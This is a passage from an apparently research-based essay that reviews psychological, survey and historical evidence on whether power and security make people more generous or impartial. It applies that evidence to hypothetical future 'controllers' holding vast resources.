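In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach theory of power. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, powerful people have plentiful rewards and few constraints, so they pursue what they want, act on impulse and judge other people less accurately. Powerless people face threats and punishments, so they hold back and watch others carefully. In the theory, the main restraints on powerful people are having to answer to someone and fearing the loss of their position.

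Secure controllers would have neither restraint. In the cheap altruism argument, security makes people kinder, but according to approach theory, it also removes their reasons to pay attention to others.

A rival view holds that power reveals the character a person already had. People who no longer need to please others can act on their own values, whether kind or cruel. The approach theory also predicts that powerful people will behave more in line with their own traits, but unlike the rival view, it predicts that power will make the average person less considerate.

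Some experiments support the rival view. In *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001), Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh found that power made people more self-serving if they saw relationships as exchanges, but more considerate if they usually put others' needs first. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues found that power led to selfish behaviour mainly among people who did not see being moral as an important part of who they were. If this is right, a controller with a weak wish to help others might act on it more freely than he does now, but the effect would depend on his character.

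### Taking other viewpoints and responding to distress

Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested part of the approach theory in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). In their first experiment, 57 students wrote about a time they had power over someone, or a time someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. An E that reads correctly to the person drawing it looks backwards to anyone facing them, so the drawing shows whose viewpoint they took. Eight of the 24 students in the high-power group drew an E that read correctly to themselves, compared with four of the 33 in the low-power group.

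Attempts to repeat this have mostly failed. FORRT's replication database entry, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, lists a failure in Many Labs 3 (2016), a project that repeated ten psychology experiments at about 20 universities. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and with American and British participants online. Only the online American group leaned in the predicted direction. In the original experiment, the odds of drawing a self-facing E were 3.6 times as high in the high-power group. Across the new samples, the odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.33. This interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and its upper end is far below 3.6, so an effect near the original size is very unlikely.

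Drawing a letter also has little to do with caring about people. Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) studied caring more directly in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*. They paired 118 students who didn't know each other and had them take turns describing something that had caused them great pain. Listeners who felt they had little power in their relationships felt more distress and compassion when the speaker was more distressed, but listeners who felt powerful did not.

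The powerful listeners judged how upset the speaker was about as accurately as the other listeners did. They were less interested in getting to know the speaker, which seemed to explain much of the difference. A controller like this would know that people were suffering but feel little about it, so better information from his advisers might not help.

However, the researchers measured each student's sense of power with a questionnaire and did not assign it, so power may dull compassion, or less compassionate people may feel more powerful. The first study in *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (Cai and Yang, 2025) also measured sense of power, and its 193 participants were more prosocial if they felt more powerful. A second study manipulated power among 199 people. Those who held power felt more grateful than those who lacked it, and this made them more inclined to repay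 kindness, though a controller who owed nobody anything would have less to repay.

### Leaders who divided real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people actual control over other people's pay. In the first of two experiments, they randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders. Points were worth real money, and by default a leader received 220 and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or gain 50 points by reducing the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some could also gain 150 points by reducing the followers' total by 180.

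Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows how often leaders in each experiment enriched themselves at their followers' expense. (The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from their statistical model.)

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
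|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option made selfish choices more common in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Giurge and colleagues had left out 14 leaders whose groups were too small to keep the roles anonymous. When they added these leaders back, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant.

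The design also makes it hard to tell whether power changed leaders' concern for others. Three followers shared the 60-point loss, so each lost 20 points instead of 60, and the fourth option tripled a leader's maximum gain. Leaders may have behaved worse only because each follower lost less or because the temptation was greater. That would still be worrying, because a controller could gain enormously by taking a little from each of several billion people.

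In the other experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and 3% chose the selfish option. They then appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions. Partway through, 72 of the leaders received two more followers and, later, the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 81% of those with extra power chose selfishly at least once after the first increase, compared with 53% of the others over the same rounds.

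This experiment counts against the view that power only reveals character. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but extra power corrupted them about as much as it corrupted other leaders. The extra power had the strongest effect on people with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) studied narcissism as a possible explanation and found that gaining power increased its exploitative, entitled side among people with high testosterone.

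The leaders in this experiment earned $59 on average, and some earned as much as $98. A student has many uses for an extra $40, so participants in these experiments had power without abundance. The experiments don't show whether someone whose wants were already satisfied would still take from others.

### The experiments combined

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. All the papers compared people whom researchers had temporarily made to feel more or less powerful. Those made to feel more powerful were less prosocial by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.11). The effect did not clearly depend on whether the researchers assigned people roles, had them remember or imagine having power, or showed them words about it.

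Individual effects varied widely around the average, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Zhu and colleagues tested ten possible explanations for this variation and found support for two. When other people could see the helpful act, power made people more prosocial by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of research. When nobody could see it, power made them less prosocial by 0.37, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Power also increased helping by 0.72 when the request stressed what the helper would gain, but made no difference when it stressed what others would gain.

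Together, these results suggest that power makes people more eager to look generous or to benefit from helping, without making them care more about others. There was a similar hint in the studies of social class. Both sets of results raise the worry that a sole ruler with no reputation to protect might not be generous.

But both explanations depend on few results. The ten effects for public acts come from four papers. Two of these, a thesis and a journal article, describe experiments with the same numbers of participants and proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same two experiments twice. Their table also has errors. For example, it lists an effect of −0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.14. The intervals are probably the misprints, because the effects agree with the text wherever it describes the same experiments.

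The meta-analysis provides almost no evidence about impartiality. Zhu and colleagues wanted to check whether power has a different effect when the recipient belongs to the helper's own group, but most papers didn't record group membership. In one of the few relevant experiments, *Social Power Increases Implicit Prejudice* (2010), Ana Guinote, Guillermo Willis and Cristiana Martellotta found that power strengthened people's automatic bias against other racial groups. Premise 5 predicts the opposite, although such automatic reactions are a poor guide to how people spend money.

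### Power compared with status

Helping often improves a person's reputation, so it can be hard to tell whether a powerful person helps out of concern or to gain respect. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied acts that don't raise the helper's status and may lower it. Across several experiments with 824 people, those in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when this could hurt their reputation. In one experiment, they were also more likely to do so than people in low-power or low-status roles.

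In another study, 150 people divided resources anonymously. Those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt more respected gave less. Hadar and colleagues also found that among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status were slower to speak up for others.

This is among the more favorable findings for the cheap altruism argument. People whose position depends on being admired put it at risk by helping an unpopular cause, while people who control resources directly can help without that risk. A secure ruler would control resources directly. Rival controllers who cared about each other's opinion might be more like people who depend on admiration, even if each had a galaxy.

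The finding on anonymous giving is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, which found a negative effect for private acts. Hadar and colleagues only measured how powerful those 150 people felt, so generous people may have felt more powerful to begin with. Neither result is strong enough to refute the other.

### Minutes of power and decades of power

More than 60% of the effects that Zhu and colleagues collected came from asking people to remember or imagine having power. These tasks don't make people less dependent on others. A student who spends five minutes writing about when he captained a football team still has to please his teachers afterwards. Giurge and colleagues object that participants may also guess what the study is about and behave as they think a powerful person should.

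The exercise may not make people feel powerful at all. Lammers et al. found that its effects depend on how easily people can recall a suitable memory, and suggest this as one reason for failed replications. A central claim of the approach theory is that power makes people more willing to pursue rewards, but *Social and Personal Power* discusses a replication in which people who recalled having power were no more willing to do so than a control group. The original researchers blame this result on a change in the instructions.

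Even when laboratory experiments give participants real power, it ends within hours. Someone who holds power for decades could come to think that he deserves it, surround himself with flatterers and forget what other people's lives are like. He could also begin to feel responsible for people he had once barely noticed. Such short experiments can't show which change is more common.

Close elections provide longer-term evidence that partly separates the effects of power from those of personality, because candidates who barely win are probably much like those who barely lose. In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found that narrowly winning a seat in the British Parliament roughly doubled the wealth Conservatives had when they died, but made no clear difference for Labour candidates. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and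 Vikrant Vig found that the assets of winning candidates in Indian state elections grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than the runners-up's assets.

Many people thus use public office to get richer, though the British result suggests that party culture or opportunity makes a large difference. Neither study shows whether holding office made anyone care less about others. The Conservatives gained mainly from outside jobs that a seat in Parliament helped them get, and someone can profit from a directorship without becoming callous.

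The most relevant evidence on executives concerns job security. Many American states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder, so managers had less reason to fear losing their jobs. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared firms covered by these laws with firms that were not. Protected managers paid their workers more, especially white-collar ones. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell.

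The managers became more generous when they were safer, but they were generous with their shareholders' money and towards people they worked with. They may also have wanted an easier life, since well-paid staff complain less. For controllers, this is better evidence of a link between security and generosity than of one between security and impartiality.

### Who gets power

Experimenters assign power at random, which isolates its effect but leaves out how people normally get it. Bendahan and colleagues point out that people who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power. If so, people who conclude that power made executives callous will overestimate what it would do to an ordinary person, and people who predict controllers' behaviour from randomly chosen students will expect controllers to be kinder than they would be.

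Keltner believes that groups usually choose kind people for power. In an interview for Experience Life's *The Power Paradox*, he argues that they give it to people who have served the greater good. If he is also right about the effects of power, having it weakens the qualities that helped people gain it.

In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (2020), Cameron Anderson, Daron Sharps and colleagues measured students' personalities before they started their careers and their power at work about 14 years later. Selfish, aggressive people had gained neither more nor less power than others, because their aggression helped them rise but their lack of generosity held them back by about as much. Sociable, energetic people gained more power.

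Other research finds that people with certain unpleasant traits are slightly more likely to become leaders. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019) and found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. In *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), Emily Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 for narcissism, but narcissists' outgoing manner explained it.

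Even a weak correlation between callousness and the ability to gain power can matter a good deal when very few people gain control. Suppose the correlation is 0.07 and one person in a billion becomes a controller. That person would be about six standard deviations above average in the ability to gain power, and therefore 0.42 standard deviations (0.07 times 6) above average in callousness, or more callous than about two thirds of people. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be more callous than almost nine in ten. If several billion voters shared control instead, there would be hardly any selection for callousness.

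These correlations come mostly from ordinary workplaces, where bosses and colleagues influence who gets promoted. Ruthlessness may help much more in seizing a country by force, and the record of actual rulers is better evidence about that. New technology could also remove some of the advantage of being kind. Keltner et al. (2008) note that subordinates can form alliances, which forces powerful people to take their interests into account. Someone whose soldiers and workers were all machines would need few human allies, so a lack of generosity might no longer hurt his chances of gaining power, while aggression could still improve them.

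## Security and values in surveys and natural experiments

The main theory behind premise 5, the claim that security widens people's concern, comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. He argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people who grow up taking survival for granted want different things from people who grow up hungry or in danger. He later used the term "existential security" for being able to take survival for granted.

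### How safety is supposed to change values

Inglehart reasoned that people prize what is scarce. Someone short of food or safety puts those first, while someone who has always had both wants other things, such as a say in decisions and the freedom to live as they choose. He also thought people form their basic values mostly before adulthood and change them little afterwards. He therefore expected a country's values to shift slowly, as generations raised in safety replace generations raised in hardship.

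Danger should have the opposite effect. Inglehart (2017) describes an "authoritarian reflex", in which threatened people unite behind strong leaders, conform strictly to their group's norms and reject outsiders. He thinks this made sense for most of history, when a tribe's land could barely feed it and the arrival of another tribe could mean starvation.

To measure values, he asked people which of four aims their country should put first and which second:

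- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

People who choose maintaining order and fighting rising prices count as materialists, those who choose protecting free speech and giving people more say in government count as postmaterialists, and everyone else counts as mixed.

In 1970, Inglehart's surveys of six Western European countries found about four materialists for every postmaterialist. Among people over 65 the ratio was more than twelve to one, while in the youngest group postmaterialists were slightly more numerous. To see whether young people became materialists as they aged, he kept surveying the same birth cohorts. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), he reported that they had not done so. Every cohort moved towards materialism when inflation rose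 or the economy shrank, then moved back when conditions improved, and the gaps between cohorts stayed roughly the same. As older people died, postmaterialists caught up with materialists.

This timing is a problem for premise 5. If values change mainly because safer generations replace older ones, that change stops when controllers stop dying. Someone who grew up afraid and later took control of a galaxy could keep the values formed in that childhood for a million years. Adults do respond to how safe they feel, as the downturns show, but in Inglehart's data their values moved around a level set early in life.

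It is also unclear what the theory predicts for someone who already has everything material. If people prize what is scarce, a controller might prize rank or admiration, which owning galaxies does not bring by itself.

### Emancipative values

None of Inglehart's four aims involves helping anyone at a cost to oneself. Christian Welzel, who worked with him for many years, built a broader index of what he calls emancipative values in *Freedom Rising* (2013). Its 12 questions cover four topics:

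- **Autonomy:** whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether they should learn obedience
- **Choice:** whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified
- **Equality:** whether women should have the same access as men to jobs, education and political office
- **Voice:** whether people should have free speech and more say in government, at work and in their communities

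Most of the data come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and whose eighth round runs from 2024 to 2026. Emancipative values are more common in richer countries and, in most of them, among younger people. Welzel's explanation is that people value freedoms once they have the money, education and contacts to use them. He also finds that people with these values tend to trust strangers more and to be less selfish, a pattern he calls benign individualism.

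Premise 5 depends on that last finding, but the evidence for it is self-reported. The rest of the index measures willingness to leave other people free. A controller could approve of divorce, free speech and women in parliament and still use every galaxy for himself, because none of these requires him to give up any resources.

### What the questions measure

Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt objected in 1991 that Inglehart's list includes inflation but not unemployment. In the early 1980s prices rose more slowly and many people lost their jobs. Someone who now worried about unemployment rather than prices had no suitable option and might choose free speech instead. The surveys would then record economic anxiety as postmaterialism. Clarke and other colleagues later tested this by replacing the item on prices with one on creating jobs, and found considerably fewer postmaterialists. Part of the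 apparent change in values may therefore have been a shift in economic worries from prices to jobs.

Education is a rival explanation for the rest. In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (1993), Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor found that people's schooling and the state of the economy at the time of the survey predicted their answers, while economic conditions in their youth added little. Inglehart and Paul Abramson replied that schooling is partly a sign of early security, because prosperous families keep their children in education longer. Both could be true, and ordinary surveys can't easily separate the effects of education from those of early security. If education is the main cause, a controller would not become more tolerant merely by becoming safer.

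Recessions offer a better test, because people don't choose when they turn 18. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo compared Americans who lived through a severe regional recession between the ages of 18 and 25 with those who did not (*Growing Up in a Recession*, 2014). For years afterwards, the first group were more likely to think that success depends on luck and that government should help the poor. This supports Inglehart's view that early experience has lasting effects, but here hardship seems to have made people kinder.

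In *Does Growing Up in a Recession Increase Compassion?* (2021), Maria Cotofan, Robert Dur and Stephan Meier studied how far that kindness extended. People who came of age in bad times were more hostile to immigration for the rest of their lives, and more hostile to other outsiders. They wanted more help for the poor, but apparently for poor people like themselves. This is some of the best evidence for premise 5, since it suggests that early security makes people less parochial, but it also suggests that security makes them less willing to share within their own country.

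### The backlash in rich countries

Nationalist and anti-immigrant parties have risen in some of the world's richest countries, which is puzzling if wealth and safety make people tolerant. Inglehart argues that many people there no longer feel secure. Rich countries' economies have kept growing since 1975, but nearly all the gains have gone to people at the top, while less educated people have lost ground.

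With Pippa Norris, he added a second explanation in *Cultural Backlash* (2019). Liberal values spread so far among the young and educated that older, more conservative people became a minority in countries whose culture they had once defined. Some of them turned to parties that promised to restore that culture, and because older people vote at higher rates, those parties' share of the vote was larger than their share of support in the population.

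Armin Schäfer re-examined the European data in 2022 and found much smaller differences between generations than this account requires. Older people were not especially likely to vote for such parties. The economic explanation is therefore better supported than the generational one.

The economic explanation protects the theory but weakens the link between abundance and security. Americans and Europeans today are richer than almost anyone in history, yet according to Inglehart, stagnating incomes were enough to make many of them feel threatened. Controllers would be at the top, so they would escape this worry, but a rival whose territory was growing faster than theirs might make them feel similarly threatened.

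### Whether the world's values are converging

If security pushed everyone towards the same tolerant values, countries should become more alike as they grow richer. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in every round from 1981 to 2022. Their data cover 406,185 people in 76 countries. National averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on those about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn to obey.

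Rich Western countries account for most of this, because they became more liberal much faster than the rest of the world. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer European countries had more distinctive values, but they found no clear link of this kind in Asia or Africa.

They give the example of Canada and Hong Kong, where income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them widened by half, but acceptance also rose by about half in each place, so these figures are compatible with wealth having much the same proportional effect on both societies.

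Other cases fit Inglehart's theory less well. The share of Pakistanis who thought obedience an important quality in children rose from 32% to 49%, while in Australia it fell from 39% to 18%. This increase is consistent with the theory because Pakistan is still poor, but some Gulf states have become very rich without becoming less religious. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that new wealth may give a society the confidence to affirm its own traditions. If that is right, security would give a controller more freedom to act on the values he already had, so a great deal would depend on what those values were.

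The trend might also stop for reasons unrelated to security. Forethought accepts that values have shifted towards self-expression as economies have developed, but offers three other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. They may have spread because they help modern economies run, in which case they could lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have conformed to each other to make trade easier and war less likely, a reason that would not apply to a controller with no trading partners or enemies.

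### Iraq under occupation

Inglehart's theory also predicts that people in great danger will be unusually hostile to outsiders. *Xenophobia and In-Group Solidarity in Iraq* (Inglehart, Moaddel and Tessler, 2006) tested this with a 2004 survey in Iraq, the year after the American-led invasion. Among the 85 societies with comparable data, Iraq had the highest level of xenophobia. Iraqis also showed extremely strong solidarity with their own ethnic group.

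The study's subtitle calls Iraq a natural experiment, but the study has no pre-war survey for comparison. Iraqis also had a particular reason to dislike foreigners, since foreign armies were occupying their country. *ECOPOL* (2006), a blog post that quotes figures from the research, reports that 87% of Iraqis in 2004 and 90% in 2006 would not want Americans as neighbours. Over the same period, the share who found life unpredictable and dangerous rose from 46% to 59%. Rejection of Americans was already so common in 2004 that it could hardly rise further, so the comparison over time adds little.

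The choice of questions matters too. The World Values Survey usually shows people a list of groups and asks which they would not like as neighbours. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2004, Wave 4* (2021), the archived record of the Iraqi data, has no valid answers from any of the 2,325 respondents to the standard item on immigrants and foreign workers. If the ranking relies on questions about particular nationalities, it may partly reflect anger at the occupiers, for whom a country at peace would have had no equivalent.

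### What war does to generosity

Studies that compare people within one country avoid some of these problems, because their subjects share the same history and government. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 16 papers that compared people who had suffered more violence in a war with people who had suffered less in the same war. Those who had suffered more joined more local groups and behaved more generously in experimental games.

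Two of the experiments compared how people affected by war treated members of their own group and outsiders. In Sierra Leone, eight years after the civil war, adults divided money with an anonymous partner. Victims of violence made selfish choices 23 percentage points less often than other people when the partner came from their own village, but there was no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant village. In Georgia, six months after the 2008 war with Russia, children more affected by the war were more generous to classmates but not to children outside their class.

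Across all the games, exposure to war raised generosity towards people's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations. The increase towards outsiders was 0.04, which is small enough to be due to chance. The figure for outsiders comes from only four estimates, compared with 12 for the in-group.

Even local trust suffered where neighbours had fought each other. During Tajikistan's civil war, rival factions lived side by side in the same villages. More than a decade later, victims trusted anonymous fellow villagers less than non-victims did, especially where the factions had been most mixed. Yet victims also joined more local groups, where they could choose whom to associate with.

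Later research has been less encouraging about generosity. Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, reanalysed the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. The table gives his standardised estimates, first for all studies and then for those whose design best separates cause from coincidence.

| Effect of exposure to wartime violence on | All studies | Strongest designs |
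|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.05 (borderline) | Below zero, not significant |
| Trust in people generally | About zero | About zero |
| Trust in one's own group | 0.05 | 0.03 (borderline) |
| Identification with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Hostility to wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feeling threatened by wartime enemies | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The effects of threat are small, but those on loyalty and hostility are consistent and show little sign of fading. So threat seems to change whom people favour more reliably than how much they give.

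This supports only part of Inglehart's theory. The authoritarian reflex he describes should make threatened people reject outsiders in general. Victims resented their enemies in particular, but Barceló found little sign that they became more authoritarian or more intolerant of groups that had taken no part in the war. But these studies can't rule out a wider effect, because the people who escaped violence also lived through a war and may have felt almost as insecure.

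If danger makes people parochial, removing it should make them more impartial, but perhaps only by making them less generous to their own group. Suppose a woman who lived through a war gives $5 to a neighbour and $2 to a stranger, and a woman who didn't gives $4 and $2. The second woman is more impartial only because she gives her neighbour less. In the results that Bauer and colleagues collected, violence likewise raised giving to the in-group and left giving to outsiders about the same. Premise 5 requires security to raise concern for outsiders, but violence hardly lowered that concern in these experiments.

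### Tolerance or impartiality

Jaime Napier and colleagues studied something closer to a controller's kind of safety in *Superheroes for change* (2018). They asked Americans to imagine being either completely invulnerable to physical harm or able to fly. Conservatives who imagined being invulnerable gave more liberal answers on social issues than conservatives who imagined flying, but their views on economic issues did not change. Imagined invulnerability is a weak substitute for real safety, but the result suggests that feeling safe can make people more tolerant without making them more willing to share.

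A direct test of impartiality has to separate it from generosity. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked 64,000 people in 60 countries to split hypothetical sums between a member of one of their own groups and someone more distant. Someone who always split the money equally would score as fully universalist. Respondents could not keep any of the money, so a stingy person could score as highly as a generous one.

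People differed greatly, both within and between countries. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022), an earlier version of the paper, attributes almost all of this variation to moral views about how to treat different relationships. Many people think they ought to favour their family or their compatriots, and more safety would not obviously change their minds.

People in more universalist countries tend to trust a wider range of people. Cappelen and colleagues think that economic incentives and democracy partly shape how widely people extend their altruism, and their working paper, *Moral Universalism*, reports tentative evidence that living under democracy makes people more universalist. Neither would make a sole ruler more universalist, because he would not live under a democracy and, if machines did all his work, would have no economic reason to deal fairly with strangers.

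The measure may understate how impartial people are. *How to properly measure moral universalism* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchene) examines a closely related American survey that told respondents to assume the American and the "global" recipient had the same income. A respondent who cares equally about both might still give more to the American because a dollar buys less in the United States. He might also picture a "global" recipient with an American income as someone from another rich country, and so never consider the world's poor.

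Tasks that split money between two people also leave out animals. Researchers who study the moral circle instead ask people how much moral concern they feel for beings such as relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals and plants. Kirkland et al. (2022) compared the results in 36 countries. The study's summary, *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), reports that people had smaller moral circles when they trusted others less, saw more inequality around them and thought that society was breaking down.

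This fits premise 5 if trust and social order are forms of security. But actual income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, had no effect, and low trust helped explain the effect of perceived inequality. A controller could therefore be perfectly safe and still have a narrow circle because he trusted nobody. Causation may also run the other way, since people who care about more beings may find it easier to trust them.

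### Concern for future generations

Future people can't threaten anyone, protest or return a favour, so concern for them is a demanding test of impartiality. In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues looked for this concern in three ways.

In a first comparison of up to 144 countries, poorer and more unequal countries scored lower on an index of long-term values and on an index of policies that protect future generations. The policy index includes low inequality as a component, so its link with inequality is partly built in. A poor government may also do little for future generations because it lacks money, even if its citizens care about them.

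The next analysis used surveys of 123,502 Europeans from 2009 to 2011. People placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing and rated how much they agreed that society should make sacrifices now to benefit future generations. Each step up the ladder was associated with 0.047 points more agreement on a four-point scale, or about 0.4 points from bottom to top. The link was weaker in more unequal countries. If that pattern continued in a straight line, the link would disappear in a country whose Gini coefficient was about 17 points above the European average. A world owned by a few controllers would be far more unequal than that. But earlier claims that inequality makes the rich less generous have held up poorly in larger datasets. The survey question also measured only people's views about what society should do.

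In the third study, which used real money, the researchers randomly gave 1,264 Americans $5, $10 or $20 and let them donate any part of it to charities that protect future generations. They carried out the decisions of ten randomly chosen participants. People with more money gave more, but the share they gave was almost identical in all three groups, as the fixed-share model predicts. However, $20 is too little to make anyone financially secure.

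People who placed themselves higher on the social ladder did give a larger share, by about 2 percentage points for each step. Law and colleagues suggest that years of comfort may make people more generous in a way that a brief windfall can't, which is close to Inglehart's view. But the ladder measures rank as well as comfort, and general abundance can't move everyone to the top. Controllers would be at the top, but so are today's billionaires, few of whom have put much money into protecting future generations.

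## Economic growth and the widening of moral concern

Value surveys go back only about fifty years. Over the past two centuries, the richest countries have become more than ten times richer, ended slavery, given women the vote and built welfare states. If wealth caused these changes, far richer controllers might extend their concern to everyone. But the changes may have had other causes, some of which would not affect a controller.

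### Growing richer and being rich

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make a society more tolerant, more democratic and more generous to the poor, and that stagnation reverses this. He means growth that benefits most citizens, not only the richest. People compare their lives with how they lived ten or twenty years ago, or with how their parents lived. When they see improvement, they care less about how they rank against their neighbours and have less reason to resent newcomers who are catching up.

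Friedman's main evidence is American history. Hostility to immigrants rose in the 1880s and 1890s, when most people's incomes were stagnating, and faded after 1900. It returned in the 1920s, when Congress set quotas that favoured north-western Europeans, and again during the long stagnation that began in the 1970s. He admits one large exception, the Great Depression, when nearly everyone knew they were falling behind, yet American politics became more generous.

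A theory like this is easy to fit to events afterwards. A reviewer of *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* objects that readers are left arguing about whether Friedman's examples support or undermine his theory. When Friedman presented the book in 2005, a questioner told him that the Indian state of Gujarat had both fast growth and intense hostility to Muslims, while the much poorer state of Bihar had no such hostility. Friedman replied that nobody should expect economics to be the only cause.

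His forecasts are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. He warned that more stagnation would make Americans less tolerant. Median household income, adjusted for inflation, was lower in 2014 than in 1999, and in 2016 voters elected a president who had campaigned against immigration. He also expected China to start liberalising politically within his audience's lifetimes if its economy kept growing. Incomes there have since risen several times over, but the government has become more authoritarian.

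Even if Friedman is right, his theory is about the effects of growing richer, not of being rich. America was already one of the world's richest countries during most of the periods he deplores, and he concludes that wealth alone doesn't stop a society from becoming intolerant. Once the yield from its galaxies stopped growing, a controller might therefore be no kinder than a family whose wages had stalled.

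That could matter for most of the future. At 2% growth a year, people would become a million times richer in about 700 years, but if Hanson is right about the limits to growth, that pace could not last. Friedman's mechanism would make people kinder while they were getting richer, but the effect would end when growth did, unless they had already written kind values into their laws or machines. The mechanism also depends on the mood of a large majority, so it predicts little about a world with one ruler.

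### Singer's expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer gives wealth a much smaller role. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he starts from the idea that people evolved to care about their relatives and those who return favours. But people who live together also have to justify what they do, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they need reasons that a neutral person could accept. Someone who accepts that his own interests count no more than his neighbour's can then ask why his tribe's interests should count more than another tribe's, and why a person's pain should count more than the same pain in a pig. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go.

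On this view, the circle of moral concern could keep widening after growth stopped, and controllers with superintelligent advisers could reason far more than anyone has so far. But in Singer's account, people start reasoning about ethics because they have to justify themselves to others, which a sole ruler would not have to do.

### Slavery

Britain grew richer while practising slavery for more than a century before turning against it. Daunton (2023) reports that British ships carried 832,047 enslaved people between 1751 and 1775, 43% of the total for all countries. So many enslaved people died in Jamaica that the owners of one estate bought 160 between 1762 and 1789 but had only 31 more at the end than at the start. Heblich, Redding and Voth, in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, estimate that wealth from slavery raised Britain's income by as much as a decade of growth, and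 raised local incomes by more than 40% in the places most involved.

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery was by then losing its value to Britain. If so, abolition would have cost Britain little and would not have been especially moral. Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued instead that British slavery was at the height of its potential and that a public campaign forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. According to The New York Review of Books, he showed that Britain could have taken over nearly the whole slave trade and a growing share of the world market for sugar and coffee. In a case study, Animal Charity Evaluators agrees that abolition would not have happened in 1807 without a well-organised movement, but adds that its supporters did not expect serious long-run harm to the economy.

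They may have underestimated the cost. History Reclaimed's *Britain, Slavery and Anti-Slavery* (2021), a campaign group's paper, cites the historian David Eltis's finding that Britain spent almost as much trying to suppress the Atlantic slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned from the trade in the 47 years before abolition. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), also counted higher sugar prices and lost business, and estimated the cost at about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. That is roughly seven times the share that rich countries now spend on foreign aid.

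This is some of the best historical evidence that a rich society will pay heavily to help distant strangers. It is weaker evidence that security makes a society willing to do so, because Parliament passed the ban during a war with Napoleon. Parliament's concern also had limits. When it ended slavery in most of the empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

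In the United States, growth strengthened slavery. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, as the cotton trade made slaves more valuable. White Southerners were getting ahead in much the way Friedman describes, yet their leaders defended slavery more fiercely in 1860 than in 1790, and it took a civil war to end slavery.

### Public social spending

Spending on pensions, health care and benefits fits the cheap altruism argument much better. In *Social spending and the welfare state*, the economic historian Peter Lindert compiled the share of GDP that governments have spent on these programmes, excluding education.

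| Country | 1900 | 1930 | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 22.4% |
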